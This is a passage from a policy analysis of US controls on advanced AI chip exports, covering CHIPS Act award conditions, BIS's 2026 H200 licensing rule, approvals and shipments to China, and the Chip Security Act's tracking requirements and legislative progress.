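A foundry could, however, refuse to manufacture an advanced AI chip that lacked a required function. This might work because TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the main manufacturers of the most advanced logic chips outside China, all have CHIPS Act awards. If all three had to refuse, a designer would have few places to go. But they signed their agreements without such a term, and the guardrails rule allows changes only by mutual consent. By agreeing to add it, each would risk its relationship with its largest customers. BIS could also impose the same duty on foundries by regulation without paying them, so a subsidy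 seems an indirect way to reach the designer.

Conditions on the foundry's own conduct fit awards better. Customer vetting is the most natural condition, because the foundry knows who ordered each design and how many chips it shipped. An award could require the firm to find out who owns a new customer, keep records of advanced orders and report suspicious ones. This would help most against front companies that order chips for banned buyers, but it would do little about chips that resellers divert later, when the foundry has no contact with the owner. The 85 percent test shows that Washington can demand tracing further down the chain, but following every AI chip through server makers and cloud companies would be much more work than estimating a share of sales.

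A subsidy award could also require a foundry or packaging plant to secure its site. This would help protect trade secrets and the chips' private keys. Anyone who copied the keys during production could later fake the chips' locations. The award could require the plant that writes the keys to limit access to them and undergo independent audits. If the designer or another contractor writes the keys, the condition would have to cover that company too, but the foundry's award might not bind it.

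Identifying chips is a more promising use of subsidies. Factories can record which wafer each chip came from and its position on the wafer, and a packaging plant can mark the finished unit, though a mark on the outside is easy to copy. A number stored permanently inside the chip is harder to fake, but the designer has to leave a place for it. Identifying chips by their manufacturing differences, as described earlier, wouldn't need a new design, but someone would have to record each chip's responses before sale. A subsidized packaging plant could do that if the designer shared its test program.

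Even simple production records could supply the register of chips that a regulator needs to notice a missing shipment. Makers of high-bandwidth memory could provide a rough cross-check, because each AI processor of a given model uses a known number of memory stacks. If a designer reported far fewer processors than its memory purchases implied, the regulator would have reason to ask why.

An award would also have to cover the right factories. TSMC's went to its Arizona subsidiary, but the company makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so a condition that applied only to the subsidized plant would miss most AI chips. The guardrails show how to avoid this. Their expansion ban binds the recipient's corporate group, and the department can hold a recipient responsible for research by related companies. Without this broader reach, as NIST pointed out, one subsidiary could collect the money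 while another did the forbidden work. A chip-marking condition could use the same structure, although TSMC would probably resist American audits of its plants in Taiwan.

### How much the money can buy

Congress capped federal investment at $3 billion per project unless the president certifies that more is necessary. The largest awards went to firms with several projects or much larger plans. Intel's award was the largest, at up to about $7.9 billion before the government converted the unpaid part into shares. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6 billion covered about 10 percent of the more than $65 billion it planned to invest in Arizona. In March 2025, TSMC raised its plans to $165 billion, which reduced the grant's share to 4 percent.

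These sums could easily pay for modest security measures. At IAPS's highest estimate, a global network of landmark servers would cost $125 million over a decade, or about 2 percent of TSMC's grant. Recording chip identities would probably be affordable too, though nobody seems to have published a cost estimate. Companies have much less reason to accept a condition in exchange for a subsidy if it might drive away customers. A foundry that lost one large designer's orders could lose more than its whole grant, and it could instead repay the government and keep the factory.

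Even the entire subsidy program is small relative to Nvidia's revenue. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. The $39 billion that Congress set aside for the whole industry equals about a third of that quarter's revenue, and Intel's award, the largest in the program, equals about six days of it. Nvidia might accept a Commerce grant to develop a security function it wanted anyway, but Commerce could hardly offer enough to make it accept a condition that threatened its sales. Permission to export is worth far more to Nvidia, and granting it doesn't use up a budget.

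Security conditions would also come late, because Commerce signed its largest manufacturing awards in late 2024 and would have to renegotiate them or wait for new money. Recipients would have little reason to renegotiate unless Commerce offered something in return, such as faster payments or relief from another obligation.

Congress could act without renegotiating any agreements by changing the tax credit for chip factories. The credit already carries its own ban on expansion in countries of concern, as NIST notes. Lawmakers could also require every firm that claims the credit on new investment to keep chip-identity records. However, they would have to write a standard that tax officials could check compliance with, and the requirement wouldn't bind chip designers without factories.

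### What the 2026 research awards demand

The newest awards come from the CHIPS Act's separate budget for research and workforce development, which NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Launches Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2023) puts at $13.2 billion. These awards can go to firms that design chips or invent security technology, which avoids some of the mismatch between designers and foundries.

They also come with different terms. Under NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), an applicant may have to give the government shares, warrants, royalties or licenses to its intellectual property. In practice, the department has asked for ownership, and it expects a minority, non-controlling stake in each of the seven companies named in the *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* of July 2026. Such a stake doesn't let officials order a company to add a security feature.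 It might even make them more reluctant to demand one, since the government would also lose money if the feature hurt sales.

The research program is stricter about who controls inventions. NIST plans terms that would require at least one American entity to own or co-own any patentable invention from the funded work for a set number of years. After that, the owner could generally sell the invention abroad, but never to a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and companies under its control. The owner could license it to a foreign adversary only under narrow exceptions. Recipients must also plan for domestic production. These terms could complicate a security mechanism meant for worldwide use. If the United States and China agreed to put the same verification hardware in both countries' chips, the owner of an American-funded patent might need an exception before a Chinese manufacturer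 could use it.

Applicants also go through a security review. For an investment in a company, NIST examines foreign ownership, physical and cyber security, and the risk that an adversary could introduce counterfeit or malicious parts into the supply chain. For a research project, it examines key people's foreign ties over the previous ten years and rates the application as low, medium or high risk. Recipients of project awards must later report certain events, including data breaches and discovering that others are using the funded technology for military purposes. NIST can then change or end the award. The duty to report military use comes close to a safeguard on how buyers use a product, but it applies only once the recipient learns of the use, and the published terms don't require the recipient to check for it.

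Little of the money has gone to chip security. *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026) describes $2.013 billion promised to quantum computing firms in May. The July round was worth $874 million. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) describes a third round, in October, for power chips and materials. The three rounds total roughly $3.3 billion, and the clearest support for chip identity in them is up to $34 million for OBSIDIA Semiconductors, or about 1 percent. Letters of intent are preliminary, and the department must complete further checks before it makes final awards.

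OBSIDIA plans to develop equipment that finds counterfeit and malicious components without damaging them, so that buyers can trace where their parts came from. SEMI, the industry association, lists the company's business as authenticating chips and checking their integrity. Such equipment might help export inspectors spot a fake server left in place of a smuggled one. But it is mainly meant to keep bad parts out of a supply chain, and export enforcement has to find genuine chips that have been diverted. The project would inspect chips from outside, and the department's description doesn't suggest that it would add a reporting function to them.

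The much larger letter of intent with Multibeam, for $140 million, is for packaging. Multibeam (2026) makes machines that draw circuit patterns with electron beams and plans to use the money to connect chips more densely, mainly for AI and high-performance computing. Its announcement does not mention chip identity or security. The technology might help identify chips, because an electron beam writes patterns directly instead of printing them through a fixed mask, so in principle it could give each chip a different mark. If the government wanted that work done, it would have to add it to the final award.

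NIST could fund more research on chip security. Its announcement lists "metrology for security and supply chain verification" among its research topics, along with standards for provenance and security. Metrology, the science of measurement, could here include ways to tell whether a chip is genuine or has been altered. A developer of tamper-evident enclosures would have a reasonable case for support if its project had a budget of at least $10 million. NIST planned to reopen the competition in November 2026 and accept applications until September 2029. An award could pay for a prototype and for tests by independent attackers, but a chip designer such as Nvidia would still have to decide to use the result.

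## What must an exporter of AI chips already promise?

An export license binds the company that sells the chip, while a factory grant usually doesn't. Under BIS's rule of January 15, 2026, an exporter must make nine certifications to get case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, which export control law allows, so chipmakers didn't get the formal chance to bargain that they had over the guardrails.

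| | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip's specifications and its American sales to date | Exporter |
| 2 | That the exports won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity | Exporter and foundry |
| 3 | That China and Macau get at most half as much of the chip as American customers | Exporter |
| 4 | That no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them | Buyer |
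| 5 | A description of how the buyer screens its own customers | Buyer |
| 6 | A list of intended remote users in, or based in, eight places including China and Russia | Buyer |
| 7 | That cloud providers will limit who gets models trained on the chips | Buyer and its customers |
| 8 | A description of the physical security at the buyer | Buyer |
| 9 | A test of every shipment by an independent American laboratory | Laboratory |

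### American customers first

The first three certifications protect American supply. The exporter must tell BIS how many units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, and report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power use and connection speed to other chips. It must also explain any change in these specifications since the model went on sale, which makes it harder to upgrade a chip quietly under an old name.

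The second certification is hard to satisfy if BIS reads it strictly. The exporter promises that the sale won't delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, and that foundry capacity meant for American users won't go to chips for China. But TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so a new wafer of H200s may displace a wafer of Blackwells. BIS has nevertheless approved hundreds of thousands of chips under the rule. Either it accepted that they would come from existing stock or spare capacity, or it read the promise loosely.

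The third certification is the 50 percent cap, which BIS counts in computing power:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ ½ × TPP shipped to American customers

The Chinese and American totals both count only the chip in the application. Since every H200 has the same TPP, the cap allows China one H200 for every two sold for US use. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. If ten Chinese buyers each received 75,000 H200s, the number BIS approved for Alibaba, the total would be 750,000, and Nvidia would need to have already shipped 1.5 million to American customers.

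American purchases of Blackwell chips don't add to the H200's allowance. As American customers move to newer models, the H200's American sales total stops growing, and so does its allowance. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have no American sales and therefore no allowance. The exporter can't easily switch to the next model either, since the rule is meant for chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

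BIS can check the cap fairly easily because the evidence is in the exporter's sales records. But the cap doesn't fix a ratio between China's total computing power and that of the United States. An exporter with several eligible models could sell China up to half as many of each as it sells in the United States.

### What the buyer has to promise

The fourth certification bars military and intelligence users, and any use in nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also excludes companies on the Entity List, and it covers remote access, so a Chinese cloud company may not rent the chips to a military laboratory. The buyer describes how it screens customers to prevent this, and the exporter passes the description to BIS. The rule sets no standard for the screening, such as whether to check who owns a customer or how often to repeat the checks.

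The exporter must then list the remote users the buyer expects to serve who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have a parent company there. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be almost its whole customer list. The exporter submits the list with its application, but cloud customers change daily. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, although BIS could set one in the license.

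The seventh certification applies to buyers that rent out computing power, and it covers models as well as chips. A trained model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware. Unless BIS agrees, the cloud provider and its customers may not pass weights trained on the licensed chips to any user not disclosed in the license application. They also may not give a banned party remote access to a model trained on the chips, even indirectly. If a company trained a public chatbot on H200s, it would have to keep military users from logging in under another name.

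Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Read literally, the certification would stop a cloud company from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, because the company could not know who would download the weights. The rule doesn't mention publication, so exporters have to guess whether BIS would treat it as a transfer. BIS would also struggle to prove a breach, since the weights don't record which chips produced them.

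The buyer's last promise is physical security. The exporter describes how the buyer protects the chips, but BIS hasn't set minimum requirements for guards, locks or inventory checks. The description covers only the final buyer, so it needn't include warehouses that store the chips in transit.

These five certifications contain the rule's main customer safeguards, and most of the evidence for them comes from the buyer. The exporter may rely on the buyer to confirm what cloud customers will do. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but it can't search a data center in Shenzhen without Chinese cooperation. The certifications still have some legal value because they make it harder for an exporter that ignored warning signs to claim ignorance.

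### What the laboratory tests

The ninth certification relies on independent testing instead of the buyer's assurances. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee.

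BIS's press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the test as verifying "performance and security". The rule itself names only performance measures, such as TPP and memory bandwidth, and requires no on-chip mechanism, but it does refer to the chip's "technical capabilities and functions". If BIS required a location check and the exporter described it in the application, the same laboratory could confirm that it worked.

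The laboratory chooses which chips to sample, and BIS sets no minimum number. Suppose 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 differ from the description. A laboratory that tested 50 at random would miss all of them about 60 percent of the time, and it would have to test about 300 to cut that risk to 5 percent. Sampling is reasonable for checking performance, because chips of the same model are nearly identical and a large company has little reason to include a few faster ones. But a register of identities would require the laboratory to handle every chip, because each one has its own private key.

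### How a laboratory test leads to an import duty

The laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, so Nvidia must import H200s from Taiwan before it can export them to China, and it owes the 25 percent duty on those imports. President Trump had said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the sales.

The duty comes not from the January rule but from a separate tariff under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. In November 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal called the arrangement an unconstitutional tax on exports and opened an investigation, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

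Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If customs valued them at their selling price, the duty would come to $600 million. That is 48 times the highest estimate of the yearly cost of a global network of landmark servers, so even a small discount on the duty could pay for location checks. But the duty also gives officials a financial reason to approve sales, and it does not improve security by itself.

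### Many approvals and few deliveries

By May 2026, BIS had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The quantities became public only on November 19, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips. BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. If all of these had been H200s, the cap would have required about 1.76 million American sales, but the total includes AMD's MI325X chips, which count against AMD's own sales.

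An Nvidia spokesman defended the process, saying that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, also thought the approval rate showed that BIS wasn't simply approving everything. The rate is weak evidence of careful security review, though, because the cap alone could explain many of the cuts. If all 3.4 million chips had been H200s, Nvidia would have needed 6.8 million American sales to stay within the cap. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

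The records also give reason to doubt the customer certifications. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast described as suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times reported that their offices were empty. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales to them. Nvidia or BIS would probably have learned more from visiting either office than from a written description of customer screening.

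Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Even a company already on the list could apparently pass, because the fourth certification relies on BIS's definitions of military users and doesn't mention the Pentagon's list. Commerce could close that gap by adding one sentence to the rule.

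Few of the chips reached China at first. On May 11, the shipments were still recorded as "approved, not shipped." On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler counted Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) put deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent at about 10,000 each.

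The main obstacle was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from November 6, reports that the government wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, but that those companies badly need computing power. Officials reportedly told firms in July that they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and officials wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for running the models.

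### Two governments with conflicting conditions

By August, China had begun issuing its own case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed chips outside the mainland. That conflicts with the American rule, which offers case-by-case review only for users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia, BIS presumes denial.

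Hong Kong may satisfy both governments, since it lies outside the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China. This may help explain why about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Those chips already count toward the cap as exports to China, even if no Chinese company has switched them on. A description of the buyer's own security might not cover the place where they are stored, and timing signals can't locate a chip that has no power. Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

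The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold them all in the quarter to October 25, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales would work out to only $4,000 per chip. By Reuters' figures, an eight-chip H200 server had cost about 2 million yuan on the unofficial market a year earlier, or roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, which fits better with reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales, or the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed.

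On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify about the exports before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

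The halt costs Nvidia little. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of its revenue for the quarter. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent, or $11 billion, and nearly four-fifths of that came from other products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. Buyers who find the H200's terms too burdensome can apparently buy more of a weaker chip without making the nine promises.

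This weakens the H200 license as a way to get new security features. If Washington required the H200 to report its location, Beijing, already suspicious of back doors, would have another reason to keep it out, and Nvidia would have to weigh the engineering work against sales that may not resume. Washington would have more leverage when licensing a chip that foreign buyers could freely import.

### Permissions for trusted buyers

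BIS can also vet a company or site in advance and approve it as a validated end user. Suppliers can then ship certain goods there without a separate license each time. The buyer gets faster, more predictable deliveries, and BIS can ask for safeguards before granting the status.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to apply this approach to chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule aimed to give those willing to accept safety and security measures access to the best American models and large chip clusters. Data center operators could become validated end users if they met common standards, including the controls of FedRAMP High, the security baseline for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. They also had to report on their chips and limit how much of their computing power they placed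 in any one country outside a group of close allies.

The baseline security duties were due to begin on January 15, 2026 (Hogan Lovells), but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements (Greenberg Traurig). Guidance issued a year later still described a policy of non-enforcement (BIS, 2026), although people often call the rule withdrawn. Non-enforcement is easier to reverse than a repeal. BIS showed that it could write a security standard for data centers around the world, but we don't know whether operators would have met it or whether inspectors could have caught those that didn't.

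The guidance also included a reminder to exporters that a requirement BIS introduced in November 2023 remained in force. A company with its headquarters in China, or with a Chinese parent, needs a license for advanced chips wherever its data center is.

Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory chips in China, lost the validated status that had let them receive American chipmaking tools there without individual licenses. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* says that annual licenses replaced the expired status, which leaves the companies uncertain each year about future tool shipments. Annual licenses suit a government that wants to add conditions, because it can revise their terms at each renewal, unlike the terms of a signed CHIPS Act award. For instance, BIS could ask both companies to report how much high-bandwidth memory they sell to each chip designer, as a cross-check on the number of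 AI processors. But a factory takes years to pay for itself, and a firm that can't count on getting tools may invest less or look for suppliers outside American control.

### The Gulf agreements

In the Gulf, the United States has negotiated with governments as well as companies. As part of an AI partnership announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also promised to invest in data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department did not describe in detail in its announcement.

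These agreements seem better suited to on-chip conditions than the H200 licenses. The buyers want the newest chips and have few equally good alternatives, and their governments welcome the imports. A government that has promised to prevent diversion can also let American inspectors in, which Beijing has little reason to do. But the deals are large, and American companies and officials also want the sales and the investment, so Washington might hesitate to halt shipments over a late report or a failed location check.

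The remote-access rule of November 2026 extends licensing to more such buyers. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center now needs a license for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. A Malaysian operator that hosts a Chinese AI company must therefore get a license from BIS, which could ask in return for customer checks, usage records or a location function. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so officials outside the bureau may also help decide what those licenses require.

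## Would the Chip Security Act settle the matter?

Under the January 2026 rule, a laboratory tests AI chips before they leave the United States, but after that BIS relies mostly on the buyer's promises. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass within weeks as part of the annual defense bill, would require exporters to have a reliable way to tell, after export, whether a chip has been smuggled to a country such as China. But Commerce would decide what counts as reliable, and it could settle for someone visiting the data center and counting the chips.

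### What Commerce would have to require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors the House bill. He offered his latest full text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the defense bill in June. It would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center AI chips, and servers containing them, whenever someone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The mechanism must be able to show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce names. The requirement would not cover gaming cards, ordinary processors or chips inside the United States.

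The bill accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal timing, using landmark servers and secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

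An attestation here is a company's formal statement, not the cryptographic reply that a chip signs. The company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company running its own data center in Ireland might only have to file a statement, while a new operator in Malaysia might have to answer signal checks. That would focus the effort where smuggling is most likely. Commerce could also carry out the law this way without adding a function to any chip.

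Several clauses reassure chipmakers. Nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. These clauses don't forbid such features, so Commerce might still ask for them under other powers. Foundries are exempt unless they also design the chip. However, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in manufacturing a chip for export, and could, but need not, keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. A regulator needs such a record to notice a missing shipment, and TSMC might therefore have to help build it despite the foundry exemption.

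The bill would do little to detect diversion of the H200s that BIS licenses for China. If a Chinese buyer passed its chips to a military laboratory in another Chinese city, the chips would still be in the country named on the license. An inventory at the buyer's site might show that they were missing, but a timing check precise only to a few hundred kilometers might not.

### How the bill changed

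Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025, and the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later with four Republican and four Democratic sponsors. Most of the important revisions first appeared that July in the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025).

| | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
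|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What chips need | Location verification | One of the listed mechanisms | A mechanism that can detect diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Accepted mechanisms | Undefined | Audits, company statements, signal checks or others | Largely the same list | Largely the same list |
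| Reporting | Exporters report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The same | The rule must require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is not diverted | The rule may require it |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | The same | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The original bill would have required location checks on every covered chip within six months. It would also have required Commerce to study ways to verify what computations a chip performs and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June 2026 text includes neither study, although Commerce could still examine such methods under a general heading.

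The bill's reporting requirement improved and then weakened. Under the 2025 wording, an exporter that never looked for diversion would have had little to report. The committee version required exporters to report an absence of evidence, which suits signal timing, because a slow or missing reply is only a reason to investigate. In June, Huizenga's amendment changed "includes" to "may include", so Commerce could leave this duty out.

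The waiver became harder to use. The July 2025 draft let Commerce suspend the requirements with seven days' notice to Congress if foreign chips were undermining them and it had already tried extending American export controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce must find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security interests and that its other export powers haven't solved the problem. It must also send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before waiving the requirements.

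The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* reproduces a congressional action record that gives a count of 42 to 0. The recorded count is probably right, since a voice vote doesn't produce a tally.

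### When the duties would begin

If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have 210 days, until late July 2027, to recommend mechanisms to Congress, and until late September to propose a rule. The final rule and the requirement itself would be due by the end of December 2027. The mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so a method that engineers perfected during 2027 might not count.

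Commerce would assess possible improvements by the end of 2028 and could require them up to two years later. In the slowest case, designers would have until 2030, long enough to build a new function into a chip. Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that AI is advancing too quickly for this schedule. Rehman points out that the deadlines are upper limits and urges the public to press Commerce to act sooner.

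Rehman also criticizes the word "periodic". If a data center knows when auditors are coming, it can move incriminating equipment off-site, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The bill doesn't require surprise inspections, but Commerce could write them into its rule. Rehman also wants the register of chips to be mandatory, which seems the more important change.

### Could chipmakers comply?

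The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main lobby for American chipmakers, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The objection is strongest against the May 2025 version. Its 180-day deadline was about as long as IAPS estimated it would take to develop the firmware for location checks, which left no time for testing or rulemaking. Companies have long done audits and inventories, so a bill that accepts them is not infeasible as a whole. Requiring signal checks everywhere would still be risky, because a mature version is estimated to be two to four years away.

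Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the House sponsors, disputes the objection. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 12, 2026, MIT Technology Review report, he said Nvidia had privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster has an interest in repeating such a remark, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software by December 2025. The two sides may be answering different questions, since the firmware could work on honest customers' chips long before it could withstand a skilled smuggler.

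Companies that sell location technology also have a stake in which method Commerce chooses. GeoComply, which helped write a paper on the bill, could gain customers if Commerce chose signal checks but would gain little from inventories. This is another reason to be cautious about the paper's claim that nobody can extract a chip's private key, which other researchers doubt.

The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. IAPS's highest estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers is slightly more than $12 million for a single year. Ten people could write the rule and read the reports, but they couldn't count chips in data centers around the world, so exporters and their customers would presumably pay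 for most of the checking.

The budget office didn't count new license requirements as mandates on business, because no exporter has a presumption of approval. It counted the duty to supply information as a mandate on companies that don't need a license, but expected this to cost them less than $214 million a year in total.

### Who wants the bill, and why

Supporters mainly want to detect smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argues that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. Huizenga says the bill drew on industry feedback and technical help from the administration, which may explain some of its looser wording. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, argues that the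 bill would make existing export controls more effective.

The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a case in which smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. Signed replies would expose such dummies, but the bill would also accept inventories, which the dummies are meant to pass.

The bill would also require Commerce to tell Congress whether it recommends looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, and the July 2025 draft suggested faster license processing for chips with improved ones. If Commerce made these changes, a designer might recover the cost of a location check by selling more chips to countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. But the bill requires only recommendations, so companies would have to pay for the check before knowing whether the changes would follow.

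Opponents include the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, who urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to keep chip measures out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Beijing objected in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Chinese hostility matters less for this bill than for the H200, because most of the chips the bill would track are going to other countries.

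### Where the defense bill stands

Huizenga had already drafted the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the bill to the previous year's defense legislation. Defense legislation is attractive for this purpose because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three, while conservative groups including Heritage Action pressed House leaders to keep them.

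The politics shifted in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had reportedly had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limits on chip exports.

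Huang was chief executive again by December 3, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Scott endorsed the chip bills the same day, his first sign of support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported on December 4, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include all three in the defense bill. Leaders had not yet released the final text but expected to within days. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce would still choose the mechanism.

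Both chambers must still pass the bill and President Trump must sign it. He could veto it, but that would hold up military legislation and risk an override by two-thirds of each chamber. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that he may have to bargain instead. The waiver and the many provisions that say Commerce "may" act would be most open to bargaining. Several lawmakers already distrust the department, partly because the administration refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

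### What the companion bills would add

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. BIS already presumes denial for the Blackwell B300, whose TPP of about 56,000 is far above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. The ban's main effect would be to stop Commerce from relaxing that policy, including in exchange for security promises from Chinese buyers.

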